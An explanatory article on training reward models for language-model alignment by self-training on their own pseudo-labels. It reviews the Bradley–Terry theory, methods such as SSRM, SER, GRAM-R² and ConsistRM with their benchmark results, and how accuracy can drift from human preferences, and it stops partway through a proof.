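# When a reward model can learn from its own labels without drifting from human preferences

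## Reward models, seed labels and what counts as drift

Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots, usually use human judgements in the last stage of training. People read two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one. A reward model learns from these marks to predict which response people will prefer, typically by giving each response a numerical score. Developers then train the language model (the *policy*) to write responses that score highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

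*Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling via Iterative Self-Training* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2024) mentions two other uses for reward models. Developers can sample many responses, keep the ones the reward model scores highest and train the policy to imitate them. They can also have the reward model label pairs of responses for direct preference optimisation, which trains the policy directly on those pairs. Either way, the reward model's mistakes pass into the policy.

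Human labels are slow and expensive to collect, but a policy can generate millions of unlabelled response pairs. Self-training uses these pairs by fitting a reward model to a small set of human labels, having it label the remaining pairs, and training it again on its own labels. The extra labels might bring the model closer to what people prefer, or they might only make it more confident in its initial mistakes.

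### Preference pairs and the Bradley–Terry formula

A preference pair consists of a prompt and two responses, and its label marks the better response. The *seed labels* are the human labels available at the start of the process, and the *seed model* is the reward model trained on them alone. A *pseudo-label* is a label written by a model and later used as a training target.

Most reward models rest on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking competitors from paired contests. If s(a) and s(b) are the scores of two responses to one prompt, the probability that a person prefers a is

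P(a preferred to b) = σ(s(a) − s(b)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. Training adjusts the scores to minimise the average of

loss = −log σ(s(winner) − s(loser))

over the labelled pairs. A winner one point ahead costs 0.31, and a winner one point behind costs 1.31. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) describes this loss as the default objective for reward modelling on pairwise data. Only differences between scores enter it, so adding a constant to every score changes nothing.

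*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) derives this curve from assumptions about how annotators choose. Each response has a true quality, each annotator adds a personal bias to the quality of each response, and the annotator picks the response with the higher total. If the difference between the two biases follows a standard logistic distribution, the formula above gives the share of annotators who choose a. Under these assumptions, most annotators choose the response with the higher true quality, and the score difference determines the size of the majority.

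*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the assumptions of the Bradley–Terry model, including that preferences are transitive, that a single score captures them and that the choice of annotator makes no difference, and notes that real data often violate them. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that when the assumptions fail, training still finds the Bradley–Terry model closest to people's actual choice probabilities, weighting each comparison by how often it occurs in the data. Kinds of pairs that are rare in the training data therefore have little influence on the scores.

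If someone prefers response a to response b, swapping the order of the two changes the label from "first" to "second". Bradley–Terry models always satisfy this rule because the swap reverses the sign of the score difference, s(a) − s(b). He and colleagues instead use a model that reads both responses together and outputs "A" or "B". Such a model can become biased towards one position, so they randomise the order of the responses in training.

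Preference data poses an unusual classification problem because swapping the two responses in a pair turns every example of "first is better" into one of "second is better". The two classes therefore have the same size and shape. Only human labels can distinguish a preference rule from its exact reverse, because unlabelled pairs look the same under both.

### The bare loop and its fixed point

In its barest form, self-training has four steps:

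1. Train the seed model on the seed labels.
2. Have the model label every unlabelled pair with whichever response it scores higher. These are *hard* labels: a plain choice, with no probability attached.
3. Train a model of the same kind on the seed labels and the pseudo-labels together.
4. Go back to step 2 with the new model.

If nothing is added to this loop, retraining does not change which response the model picks in any unlabelled pair, assuming that training always finds a model with the fewest errors on the labels it receives. The seed model already has the fewest possible errors on the seed labels because it was trained on them, and it has none on the pseudo-labels because it produced them. No other model can have fewer errors on the two sets combined, and any model that ties with it must also match every pseudo-label.

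Real training minimises a smooth loss instead of counting errors, so training a model on its own labels can change its confidence. Oymak and Gulcu (2020), in *Statistical and Algorithmic Insights for Semi-supervised Learning with Self-training*, show that multiplying all of a model's scores by an ever larger number drives the loss on its own labels to zero without changing any decision. For example, if a model gives the response it prefers in a pair a 60% chance, multiplying the scores by ten raises that chance to 98% and reduces the loss from 0.51 to 0.02. The model still prefers the same response, even if that preference is wrong.

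In their survey *Self-Training*, Amini, Feofanov and colleagues (2022) conclude that a model which labels the whole pool at once and trains on all of it ends up performing exactly as it began, and they give this as their reason for keeping only confident pseudo-labels. The claim is too strong as a prediction about real neural networks, because hardly anyone retrains them without weight penalties, early stopping or a pretrained starting point. These all change the refitted model, and the changes can improve it.

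Oymak and Gulcu work out one such case for a linear classifier, with a single informative direction hidden in noise. When the informative feature follows a bell curve centred on the decision boundary, a least-squares refit returns the seed classifier multiplied by a constant. This holds at any confidence threshold, so filtering alone does not improve the classifier. Penalising large weights, with no filter, does turn it towards the informative direction. The penalty shrinks weights most along directions in which the data vary little, and in this set-up the data vary most along the informative direction. The penalty would presumably turn the classifier the wrong way if the most variable feature of the pairs were something people do not care about.

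Any gain in accuracy must therefore come from something the bare loop lacks. Filtering is one possible source, though apparently not enough by itself. Another is smoothness, which requires similar pairs to receive the same label. A second source of information could also supply labels that the model would not have produced. Finally, pretraining may have given the model knowledge that a few seed labels only partly bring out.

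### Why unlabelled pairs need an assumption

Ben-David, Lu and Pál (2008) studied a general form of the problem in *Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help?*. They assumed the learner knows the full distribution of the inputs, which is more than any pool of unlabelled examples could provide, and asked how many labels it would still need if nothing linked that distribution to the labels.

Ben-David and colleagues' simplest case has inputs on a line and a true rule that labels everything to the left of some threshold positive. A learner with no unlabelled data can reach an error of ε, with probability 1 − δ, from at most ln(1/δ)/ε labels. A learner that knows the whole input distribution still needs about half as many, because every threshold between the last positive label and the first negative one fits the labels. The learner has to choose a single guess in that gap, and the guess is accurate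 to within ε only if the true threshold lies in a stretch holding at most 2ε of the probability. Knowing the distribution only helps the learner place its guess in the middle of the gap, which roughly halves the number of labels it needs. For noisy labels, and for rules built from several intervals, the saving is also at most a constant factor. They conjectured that this limit holds far more widely.

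Researchers disagree about how widely this result applies. *Unlabeled Data* (Singh et al., 2008) describes large classes of problems on which learners do significantly better with unlabelled data. *Unlabeled Data Does Provably Help* (Darnstädt, Simon and Szörényi, 2013) disputes the belief that the saving must be marginal unless the true rule and the input distribution are compatible in some way. *When can unlabeled data improve the learning rate?* (Göpfert, Ben-David and colleagues, 2019) describes the conditions for an improvement as still not fully understood. The core of the proof, that the inputs alone do not identify the true rule when several rules fit every label, carries over to reward models more than the factor of two does.

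In a hypothetical set of 1,000 seed pairs, the response people preferred is always both more accurate and longer. "Choose the more accurate response" and "choose the longer response" therefore both match all 1,000 labels. The seed model then labels 100,000 new pairs, in 20,000 of which the shorter response is more accurate. The two rules give opposite labels on those 20,000 pairs, and no human labels on them show which rule is right. If people care about accuracy but the seed model has learned to prefer length, it will mislabel all 20,000 and then train on those labels. The wrong labels are consistent with the seed labels and with one another, and the training loss could look the same as it would for a model that had learned accuracy.

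To tell the two rules apart, a developer needs an assumption about how pairs relate to labels. For example, the developer might assume that padding a response with empty sentences does not change which response people prefer. The accuracy rule satisfies this assumption, but the length rule violates it by labeling some pairs one way and their padded copies the other.

Such an assumption has to be true, and plausible ones can mislead. A popular assumption is that the boundary between two classes runs through a region with few examples. Ben-David and colleagues give a counterexample with two bell curves, one for each label, whose centres lie two standard deviations apart. Together they form a single hump, and the best boundary runs through its peak. Preference pairs may well look like this. Sun and colleagues work through a case where the quality of one language model's responses follows a bell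 curve. The quality difference within a pair then follows a bell curve centred on zero, so examples are densest at the boundary between "first is better" and "second is better". Oymak and Gulcu's negative result also concerns data with this shape.

### Drift, and the error that matters

A model that has learned the length rule and keeps to it is wrong from the start, but it does not drift. *Drift* means a fall, over rounds of self-training, in the model's agreement with the *majority preference*, the response that most people in the target population would choose. The fall may be overall or confined to an identifiable kind of pair, and a confined fall is easy to miss. Suppose agreement rises from 80% to 84% on nine tenths of the pairs and drops from 70% to 50% on the rest. Overall agreement rises from 79% to 80.6%, even though the model now does no better than chance on one pair in ten.

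Test sets seldom record the majority preference. They usually hold one person's choice for each pair, and that person may belong to the minority. Let r be the rate at which single labels differ from the majority preference, and d the model's true error, measured against the majority. The model disagrees with a label either because the model is wrong and the label right, or because the model is right and the label wrong. If the two kinds of mistake are independent, as Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, assume, then

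observed error = d(1 − r) + (1 − d)r = r + d(1 − 2r),

which rearranges to

true error = (observed error − r)/(1 − 2r).

If 25% of the test labels are wrong (r = 0.25) and a reward model disagrees with 30% of the test labels, its true error is (0.30 − 0.25)/(1 − 0.50), or 10%. A perfect model would disagree with 25% of the test labels.

*Learning in the Presence of Corruption* (2015) covers the same case. The correction for symmetric flips only rescales and shifts the error count, so it doesn't change which of two models has the lower error, and this makes the formula useful for tracking drift. But the noise also makes differences in error look smaller. At r = 25%, a two-point rise in observed error means a four-point rise in true error. The correction doubles sampling error as well, so with 1,000 test labels, the 10% estimate of true error has a margin of nearly six points either way. The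 estimate also depends heavily on r. If the flip rate were 20%, the same observed error of 30% would mean a true error of about 17%.

The conversion's weak point is its assumption that label flips and model errors are independent. If they tend to fall on the same pairs, it underestimates the model's true error. Sun and colleagues reasonably assume that annotators err more often when two responses are close in quality, which the Bradley–Terry formula also implies, and reward models probably find those pairs harder too. Suppose half of the test pairs are clear, with 5% of labels flipped and a model error of 2%, and half are close, with 45% flipped and a model error of 18%. The averages are still r = 25% and a true error of 10%, but the observed error is 26.8%, which the conversion turns into 3.6%.

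Shared bias causes the same problem. If the annotators who wrote the seed labels also wrote the test labels, and they like long answers more than the wider population does, the model can learn that preference and agree with the test labels where both differ from the majority. Lam and Stork (2003), in *Evaluating Classifiers by Means of Test Data with Noisy Labels*, derived upper and lower bounds on the true error when the labeller and the classifier are not independent. By simple counting, if the observed error is 30%, the flip rate is 25% and nothing is known about how the model's errors overlap with the labeller's, the true error could be anywhere from 5% to 55%.

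Collecting several labels for each test pair and scoring the model against the majority vote narrows this range if the voters represent the population. But close pairs need many votes. When the population splits 55 to 45, a panel of five finds the majority preference only 59% of the time.

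## How reward models are trained on their own labels, and what was gained

A model that retrains on all of its own labels tends to reproduce its original choices, so published methods add something to the loop. The simplest addition is a confidence filter, which keeps only the model's highest-confidence pseudo-labels. He et al. tested one in 2024 and called it semi-supervised reward modeling (SSRM).

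### SSRM: a single confidence threshold

SSRM (He et al.) adds a filter to the basic loop, between labelling and retraining. The model answers "A" or "B" for every unlabelled pair, and the probability it assigns to its answer is its confidence. SSRM drops every pair with confidence below 0.8, then trains the model for one pass on the seed labels and the remaining pseudo-labels. It runs three rounds, relabelling the whole pool each time.

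Training restarts from the original language model in every round, because He and colleagues expected repeated passes to cause overfitting. Only the labels carry over between rounds. Each new model has to learn its own rule for the confident pairs, and may then treat the uncertain pairs differently from the previous model. Accuracy can rise or fall only because of these differences.

The pool held about 700,000 pairs from eight public preference datasets. Llama3-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model from Meta, received labels for one sixteenth of the pairs (43,750). Gemma-2B, a smaller model from Google, received labels for a quarter (175,000). For both models, He and colleagues hid the remaining labels and measured accuracy on RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 pairs in four categories: Chat, Chat Hard, Safety and Reasoning.

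Llama3-8B scored 68.83% after training on its seed labels, then 78.98%, 82.78% and 84.19% over the three rounds. The same model trained on every label scored 86.21%. The *gap recovered* is the gain from self-training divided by the gain that full labelling would have brought:

(84.19 − 68.83)/(86.21 − 68.83) = 15.36/17.38 = 88%.

Gemma-2B rose from 52.44% to 62.54%, which is 76% of the way to the 65.76% it reached with all labels. Nearly all of the gain came in the first two rounds.

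These percentages depend heavily on the size of the seed. He and colleagues also trained Llama3-8B on a quarter of the labels with no self-training, and it reached 83.72%. On the favourable reading, three rounds of self-training improved the model as much as about 131,000 further labels would have. But a developer who already had those labels could have gained only 2.5 more points. He and colleagues chose the smaller seed for Llama3-8B because it left more room for improvement.

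The third model He and colleagues trained, PairRM (0.4 billion parameters), was already a reward model, so they used no seed labels, only pseudo-labels. Its average score rose from 58.03% to 70.12%, but its Chat Hard score fell from 53.29% to 42.98%, after a low of 38.38% in the second round. This looks like drift confined to one kind of pair, and it left the model less accurate than chance on those pairs.

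| PairRM | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before self-training | 90.22 | 53.29 | 39.80 | 48.80 | 58.03 |
| After three rounds | 91.51 | 42.98 | 88.91 | 57.09 | 70.12 |

The average counts the four categories equally, so the 49-point rise in Safety added 12.3 points to it. This is slightly more than the net gain because the other three categories got marginally worse overall.

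He and colleagues attribute Gemma-2B's Chat Hard problem to a conflict over length, since the Chat category tends to favour longer responses and Chat Hard shorter ones, and a small model has trouble satisfying both. The same explanation may hold for PairRM, although its Chat score was already high and rose by barely a point. Self-training is probably not the cause of Gemma-2B's low Chat Hard score, which stayed near 36% throughout and reached only 37.50% when the model was trained on every label. Llama3-8B improved from 40.79% to 59.21%, but it had reached 64.04% a round earlier, and the average score alone would not have shown that drop either.

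### SER: two filters and a stopping rule

Huang, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Evolved Reward Learning for LLMs*, use a more elaborate filter. Their method, SER, gives each response its own score between 0 and 1, which they treat as the probability that the response is good. Each round then proceeds as follows:

- The first filter keeps pairs in which one response scores above 0.55 and the other below 0.45.
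- If too few pairs pass, a second filter keeps pairs whose scores differ by at least 0.3, even if both responses look good or both look bad. A pair scored 0.9 and 0.6 fails the first filter but passes the second.
- If too few pairs pass the second filter either, training stops. On HH-RLHF, a dataset of conversations with human preference labels, "enough" meant about 600.

The selected pairs are added to the training data from earlier rounds, and the model is retrained with a loss that penalizes it unless it scores the preferred response above the rejected one by a set margin. Huang and colleagues found that the first round raised accuracy most, by 4.54 points on average. The second round used the same filter and helped least, and it lowered Llama2-13B's accuracy on one dataset. Accuracy rose again in the third round, when they switched to the second filter.

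*PerSPL* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a general weakness of thresholds on single responses, which the first filter shares. A pairwise loss depends only on the difference between two scores, so training does not determine their absolute level. Scores of 0.6 and 0.4 give the same loss in SER as scores of 0.8 and 0.6, but only the first pair passes the filter. Some of the filter's selections may therefore reflect an arbitrary offset for each prompt.

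The stopping rule counts confident pairs, but a model can grow more confident without growing more accurate. A reward model that was growing more confident in its own mistakes would therefore keep passing the test.

SER's seed is 15% of the labels set aside for reward modelling, but this figure understates how much labelled data a developer would need to collect. Huang and colleagues first fine-tune the language model on preferred responses from a separate 30% of each dataset. Reward modelling gets 65% of the dataset, so the seed is just under 10% of the whole, and the two stages together can draw on preference labels from about 40%. The comparison with the fully labelled model is fair because that model gets the same initial fine-tuning. Huang and colleagues also tuned the three thresholds on reward-model performance, which requires labelled pairs too.

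The table sets the Llama3-8B results for SER beside those for SSRM. All scores are percentages of pairs judged correctly.

| Method and model | Test data | Seed labels only | After self-training | All labels | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSRM, Llama3-8B | RewardBench | 68.83 | 84.19 | 86.21 | 88% |
| SSRM, Gemma-2B | RewardBench | 52.44 | 62.54 | 65.76 | 76% |
| SER, Llama3-8B | HH-RLHF | 56.90 | 68.56 | 70.45 | 86% |
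| SER, Llama3-8B | Summarize | 58.01 | 68.42 | 68.61 | 98% |
| SER, Llama3-8B | UltraFeedback | 62.54 | 74.46 | 73.92 | 105% |
| SER, Llama3-8B | Stack Overflow | 69.00 | 70.80 | 69.00 | undefined |

Symmetric, independent noise in the test labels shrinks both gains by the same factor, so it leaves the gap recovered unchanged.

The last two rows need more caution. GPT-4 wrote the UltraFeedback labels, so the 74.46% measures agreement with GPT-4 rather than with people. UltraFeedback is also one of the eight datasets in the SSRM pool. On Stack Overflow, where the labels come from users' votes, the seed model already matched the fully labelled one, so the 1.8-point gain is not evidence that the method saved labels. The gain might reflect a real benefit of filtering or chance in a single run, since the results table gives no spread over repeated runs.

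On HH-RLHF, the seed model scored only 56.9%, which seems low given that it had roughly 11,500 labelled pairs, going by the dataset sizes in Huang and colleagues' paper. Part of the later gain could come simply from more training. A useful control would train the seed model on its seed labels for as many steps as the self-trained model receives in total, but neither the SSRM nor the SER experiments include one.

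SER did better when Huang and colleagues started from a larger seed. With 60% of the human labels, it reached 71.83% on HH-RLHF, 1.4 points above the model trained on all of them. When GPT-4o instead of people labeled the 15% seed, SER reached 67.64%, less than a point below the version with human seed labels.

### A convergence theorem and a counterexample

Huang and colleagues also offer a theorem to explain why SER works. It concerns single answers, each either good or bad, and has two assumptions:

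- The seed model labels more than half of all answers correctly.
- In every round, when the model's probability is far enough from one half to pass the filter, its label is correct with probability at least α, for some α above one half.

The conclusion is that accuracy never falls from one round to the next, so it converges to a level at least as high as the seed model's.

If accuracy never falls, it must converge, because it cannot exceed 100%. But the proof does not establish that accuracy never falls. It assumes that retraining on mostly correct labels improves performance on similar data and reinforces correct predictions. Neither assumption covers the answers the filter removed, which may not be similar to the ones it kept.

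A hypothetical set of 1,000 pairs shows how this can go wrong (the same arithmetic works for single answers). The seed model has high confidence on 400 pairs, where it simply picks the longer response and is right 75% of the time. It has low confidence on the other 600, where it judges by content and is right 70% of the time. The filter keeps only the 400 high-confidence pairs, and a new model trains on them from scratch. "Choose the longer response" fits every one of those labels, so the new model learns only that rule. On the other 600 pairs, the longer response is better only 52% of the time, so the new model is right on 52% of them, compared with 70% for the seed model.

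| | 400 confident pairs | 600 other pairs | All 1,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed model | 300 right (75%) | 420 right (70%) | 720 right (72%) |
| Retrained model | 300 right (75%) | 312 right (52%) | 612 right (61%) |

Accuracy falls from 72% to 61%, even though both assumptions still hold. The seed model was right more than half the time, both overall and on its confident pairs. The retrained model is also right more than half the time on each kind of pair, and therefore on any mixture of the two. Further rounds do not restore the lost accuracy, because the model now assigns every new pseudo-label by length.

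The theorem would still fail with a stricter α. If the longer response is better in all 400 confident pairs, every pseudo-label is correct, yet the seed model gets 820 of the 1,000 pairs right and the retrained model gets 712. A model trained on correct labels for one part of the data can still learn a rule that fails on the rest. The theorem lacks a condition that relates the confident pairs to the others.

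Keeping the seed labels in the training set, as SSRM does, offers some protection. If the seed contains pairs like the 600, the length rule gets many of them wrong, so training on them pushes the model to keep using content. This protection weakens as pseudo-labels accumulate. In the third SSRM round for Llama3-8B, seed labels made up only 12% of the training data.

SER's measured accuracy mostly rose, but the theorem does not explain the rise. Huang and colleagues write that the method still needs a rigorous theoretical analysis.

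### What calibration can add

A confidence filter works well only if the confidence scores are accurate. A model is *calibrated* if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right on 80% of the pairs it judges with 80% confidence. He et al. checked this for Gemma-2B. After training on the seed labels, the model was underconfident in the middle of the range. After three rounds of SSRM, its confidence was higher and closer to its actual accuracy. This is good evidence that, over the pool as a whole, the training was not just raising the model's confidence in its errors.

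Calibration limits the number of wrong pseudo-labels. With a threshold of 0.8, a calibrated model gets at most 20% of the retained pairs wrong. This satisfies the second assumption of SER's theorem, with α equal to the threshold, but not the missing condition. The seed model in the counterexample could be perfectly calibrated, with 75% confidence on the 400 pairs and 70% on the other 600. A threshold of 0.72 would then select exactly the 400 pairs from which the model would learn the length rule.

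A model's confidence can also match its accuracy overall while being far too high for one category of pairs. Among pairs with 90% confidence, a model might be right on 98% of ordinary pairs but only 18% of pairs with an unusually short correct answer. If the unusual pairs make up a tenth of the total, the overall accuracy is 0.9 × 98% + 0.1 × 18% = 90%. The calibration curve shows no error at that confidence level, but the filter still passes a group of mostly wrong labels.

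When only one person labels each test pair, 80% agreement with those labels is also ambiguous. People might split 80 to 20 on every pair, with the model always picking the majority's response, or they might all agree on every pair, with the model wrong on 20% of them. The calibration curve would be the same in both cases, but the pseudo-labels would always match the majority preference in the first, while 20% of them would be wrong in the second.

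Finally, calibration needs human labels, and it needs them again after each round, because training on hard labels pushes confidence upwards. He and colleagues could draw their curves because they still had the labels they had hidden. Xu and colleagues build the repeated check into the loop. Their method predicts the preferences of individual users, so its target is each person's choice and not the majority preference. It works with single responses in four steps:

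1. Train a reward model on each user's labelled comparisons, with a penalty that pulls the average score of every pair towards zero. This makes scores more comparable across prompts.
2. For each user, fit a rising curve that converts a score into the probability that the response belongs on the preferred side. Only that user's human labels enter the fit.
3. Pseudo-label responses with a high or low enough probability and ignore the rest.
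4. Train a freshly initialised model on both kinds of label, refitting the curves after every pass, and repeat.

With 25 labelled pairs per user from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between chatbot responses, this reached 83.0% on held-out comparisons. LoRe, a method with the same scoring architecture and no unlabelled data, reached 81.3%. The results varied by two to three points across five runs, so that difference alone is weak evidence. On human judgements of Reddit summaries, with 100 labelled examples per user, the scores were 70.7% and 65.3%, although a third method without unlabelled data reached 70.0%. (*Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback* (2025) also applies a threshold to single responses, but trains the policy directly.)

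### GRAM-R²: adding written reasons

More recent work changes what the model learns from each pseudo-label. *GRAM-R²* (Wang, Mu and colleagues, 2025) trains a reward model to write an explanation before it gives its verdict. The conference version appeared in March 2026.

Wang and colleagues first train a separate 14-billion-parameter model to justify a given label, using 40,500 comparisons with written human feedback. This model writes explanations for one million labelled pairs, and the reward model learns to produce both the explanation and the label. Then, in each of three rounds of self-training, the reward model labels 750,000 new pairs from Stack Exchange by majority vote over several attempts. They keep the 500,000 most confident labels, have the separate model explain them, and retrain the reward model on all the data so far.

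The explaining model takes the pseudo-label as given, so it can write a plausible argument for a wrong label. The filters remove explanations that are too long, badly formatted or inconsistent with the label, but they do not test whether the argument is true.

On RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model can detect subtle errors and ignore style, the 8-billion-parameter version scored 85.7%, compared with 79.2% for an ordinary generative reward model trained on the same million labels. (The larger gains in the paper's introduction match the scores after a vote over 16 attempts.) Scores rose by 8.7 points in mathematics, 8.1 in code and 7.6 in safety, but only 1.2 in chat. Reasoning can check answers in mathematics and code, whereas chat labels depend more on taste.

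Wang and colleagues removed parts of the method to see what each contributed:

| Version of GRAM-R² | RM-Bench accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full method | 85.7% |
| Reward model writes its own explanations for the unlabelled pairs | 84.1% |
| No training on the million labelled pairs | 82.6% |
| No explanations, only labels and pseudo-labels | 80.4% |

The bottom row is the closest to SSRM, and it beats the ordinary reward model by just 1.2 points. Most of the gain therefore depends on the explanations, which bring in information from human-written feedback and from a larger model. GRAM-R² also had a final round of training on those 40,500 annotated comparisons, which the ordinary reward model apparently did not. The 6.5-point difference measures the effect of the whole training procedure and overstates what the unlabelled pairs contributed.

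Accuracy peaked when Wang and colleagues' filter kept 500,000 pairs per round. They attribute the lower accuracy at 300,000 pairs to too little information, and at 700,000 to too many wrong labels. They ran the self-training loop only once, with the 8-billion-parameter model, and reused its data to train a 3-billion-parameter one. The smaller model therefore learned from a stronger model's labels when it rose from 77.1% to 83.8%.

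### ConsistRM: adding a memory of past labels

*ConsistRM* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) keeps a record of every pseudo-label a pair of responses has received. Its reward model judges each pair eight times, each time writing a critique and then a verdict, which counts as +1 if it favors one response and −1 if it favors the other. To get the new pseudo-label, the method adds the average of the eight current verdicts to the average of all earlier pseudo-labels for that pair, then takes the sign of the sum. If the sum is zero, the pair gets no label.

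Suppose a pair's earlier labels were +1, −1 and +1, which average 0.33. In the current round, three verdicts are +1 and five are −1, which average −0.25. The two averages sum to 0.08, so the pseudo-label stays +1 even though most current verdicts are −1. Reinforcement learning then rewards verdicts that match the pseudo-label. A smaller reward goes to matching verdicts whose critiques resemble the other critiques of the same pair.

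The memory smooths out temporary fluctuations, but it also makes old mistakes slower to correct. If a pair has always had the label +1, eight contrary verdicts only bring the sum to zero, which leaves the pair unlabelled for that round. Reversing the label takes a second unanimous round.

Liang and colleagues report average accuracy over five benchmarks. "Current votes only" is an existing method that uses the majority of the current verdicts as the pseudo-label.

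| Starting model | Untrained | Current votes only | Human labels | ConsistRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 68.6 | 69.5 | 69.8 | 71.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.9 | 71.7 | 72.5 | 73.5 |

ConsistRM outperformed the same kind of reinforcement learning with human labels by about one point. On the benchmark closest to the majority preference, which uses human votes from Chatbot Arena, Qwen3-8B rose from 63.8% to 67.7% with ConsistRM, compared with 65.4% with human labels. Llama-3.1-8B did slightly worse with ConsistRM on the same benchmark, scoring 54.3% compared with 55.3% with human labels.

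The memory mattered most. Without it, the 8-billion-parameter model averaged 70.4%, half a point below its average before training, and its score on the RMB benchmark fell from 78.8% to 74.2%. Liang and colleagues also tried rewarding critiques for the model's confidence in its own words instead of for the critiques' similarity to one another. This reduced the smaller model's average on two benchmarks from 68.2% to about 65.5%. They attribute the drop to the model learning to be confident whether or not it was right.

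The pseudo-labels improved during training, from 80.25% correct to 91.5%. When Liang and colleagues removed the pseudo-labels that contradicted the human ones and trained again, average accuracy fell from 73.5% to 73.3%, so the remaining errors seem to have done little harm.

Liang and colleagues used human labels to choose the training pairs, although they describe the method as free of human annotation. They started from a human-labelled dataset and removed every pair on which the model's eight verdicts all matched the human label. A developer without labels could not do this, because eight identical verdicts can all be wrong. The experiment therefore does not show how well the method would work on unlabelled pairs.

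### Whether better reward models produced better policies

Higher accuracy on test pairs may not make a reward model more useful. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) studies reward models for images and text that are trained without human preference labels. A model's rank on benchmarks did not predict its rank in best-of-N selection, where the reward model picks one of several responses to the same prompt.

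He et al. ran the most direct test of self-training's effect on a policy. They had Gemma-2B label the same pairs of responses before and after self-training, and trained a policy on each set of labels. The policy scored 1.41 on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, before training on either set, 1.76 after training on the first set, and 2.29 after training on the second.

Huang and colleagues compared policies trained with SER to policies trained with a reward model that had learned from fully labelled data. On MT-Bench with Llama3-8B, the SER policy came close to the fully labelled one, winning 96 comparisons, tying 110 and losing 114. They did not train a policy with the seed model, so we can't tell how much self-training added. Wang and colleagues found that a policy trained with GRAM-R² beat a standard reference 15.6% of the time, compared with 11.6% for one trained with the ordinary generative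 reward model.

GPT-4 judged the policies' responses in all three of these experiments, so they do not settle whether people would prefer the resulting policies.

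## Expansion: when correctly labelled neighbours correct the wrong labels

Wei, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data*, connect the pairs a model labels correctly to the ones it gets wrong, which SER's convergence theorem does not do. They assume that wrongly labelled examples have many correctly labelled neighbours, and they train the new model to give neighbours the same label. The new model then cannot keep many wrong labels without contradicting a larger number of correct ones.

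The theorem applies to classification in general. For a reward model, each example is a preference pair and the two classes are "first is better" and "second is better".

### Neighbours, expansion and separation failure

Every example x has a set of altered copies, written B(x). For a photograph, these might be cropped or rotated versions, plus anything within a small distance r of one. For a preference pair, they might be the same two responses in slightly different words. Two examples are *neighbours* if they share an altered copy. The neighbourhood N(V) of a set V contains the members of V and all their neighbours.

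A class satisfies *(a, c)-expansion* if every set V that makes up at most a share a of the class obeys

share of the class in N(V) ≥ min(c × share of the class in V, 1).

With c = 5, any set containing 2% of the class has a neighbourhood containing at least 10% of it. Expansion quantifies the smoothness that Amini and colleagues call the basic assumption of semi-supervised learning.

Neighbours are only useful if they usually have the same true label. The *separation failure*, μ, is an upper limit on the share of examples with at least one altered copy whose true label differs from their own. For example, a pair counts towards μ if some permitted rewording of the better response makes it worse than its rival. Larger alterations give each example more neighbours, which raises c, but they also change the true label more often, which raises μ.

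Wei and colleagues illustrate this with classes that follow bell curves in d dimensions, with the same spread in every direction. If altered copies lie within half a standard deviation of the original, neighbours lie within one, and each class satisfies (0.5, 1.5)-expansion. A set cut off by a flat plane expands the least. If that set holds half the class, adding its neighbours moves the plane outwards by one standard deviation and raises the share to 84%, or 1.68 times as much. Tripling both distances gives (0.16, 6)-expansion.

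Expansion is a property of the whole population, not the training sample. In 10,000 dimensions, two random examples from the same bell curve lie about 141 standard deviations apart, so no two examples in a realistic sample would be neighbours. A method that only passed labels between neighbouring training examples would therefore fail. Wei and colleagues instead rely on the model to generalise, so that consistency on altered copies of its training examples carries over to examples it has never seen.

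### The training objective and the theorem

The new model minimises

(c + 1)/(c − 1) × disagreement + 2c/(c − 1) × inconsistency.

Disagreement is the share of examples on which the model contradicts the pseudo-label. Inconsistency is the share of examples with at least one altered copy that the model labels differently from the original. Penalising inconsistency is called *consistency regularisation*. The seed labels do not appear in the objective and affect the result only through the seed model.

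Both terms are necessary. Copying the seed model is the best solution to the first term alone, as in the bare loop, and a model that outputs "first" for every pair gets a perfect score on the second term alone.

The theorem has four conditions:

- The seed model mislabels less than one third of each class. Let ā be its error rate in the worse class.
- Each class satisfies (ā, c̄)-expansion for some c̄ above 3. The c in the formulas is the smaller of c̄ and 1/ā, since a set holding a share ā of a class fills the whole class once it has grown by a factor of 1/ā.
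- The separation failure is at most μ.
- The new model is an exact minimiser of the objective over the whole population.

The new model's error then satisfies

new error ≤ 2/(c − 1) × old error + 2c/(c − 1) × μ.

With c = 5, an old error of 20% and no separation failure, the new error is at most 10%. At c = 3, the first term of the bound equals the old error, so the bound doesn't guarantee any improvement.

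A Bradley–Terry model makes the same mistakes in both classes of preference pairs, so the condition on each class is no stricter than a condition on the overall error. An error measured on single human labels must first be converted as described earlier.

Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, object that a developer has to know c in advance to write down the objective, but a fixed weight gives nearly the same guarantee. Dividing the objective by (c + 1)/(c − 1) leaves disagreement plus 2c/(c + 1) times inconsistency, and that weight only rises from 1.5 to 2 as c goes from 3 to infinity. Always using a weight of 2 changes the factor in front of μ from 2c/(c − 1) to 2(c + 1)/(c − 1), which at c = 5 is a change from 2.5 to 3. The developer would still need to know c to work out how strong the guarantee is.

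### Why wrong labels lose

The proof is easiest to follow for a fully consistent model with no separation failure. Suppose 1,000 pairs represent one whole class, the seed model mislabelled 200 of them, and c = 5. Suppose also that the new model keeps 80 of those wrong labels.

1. By expansion, the neighbourhood of those 80 pairs contains at least 400 pairs of the same class.
2. At most 200 of the 400 had wrong pseudo-labels, so at least 200 had correct ones.
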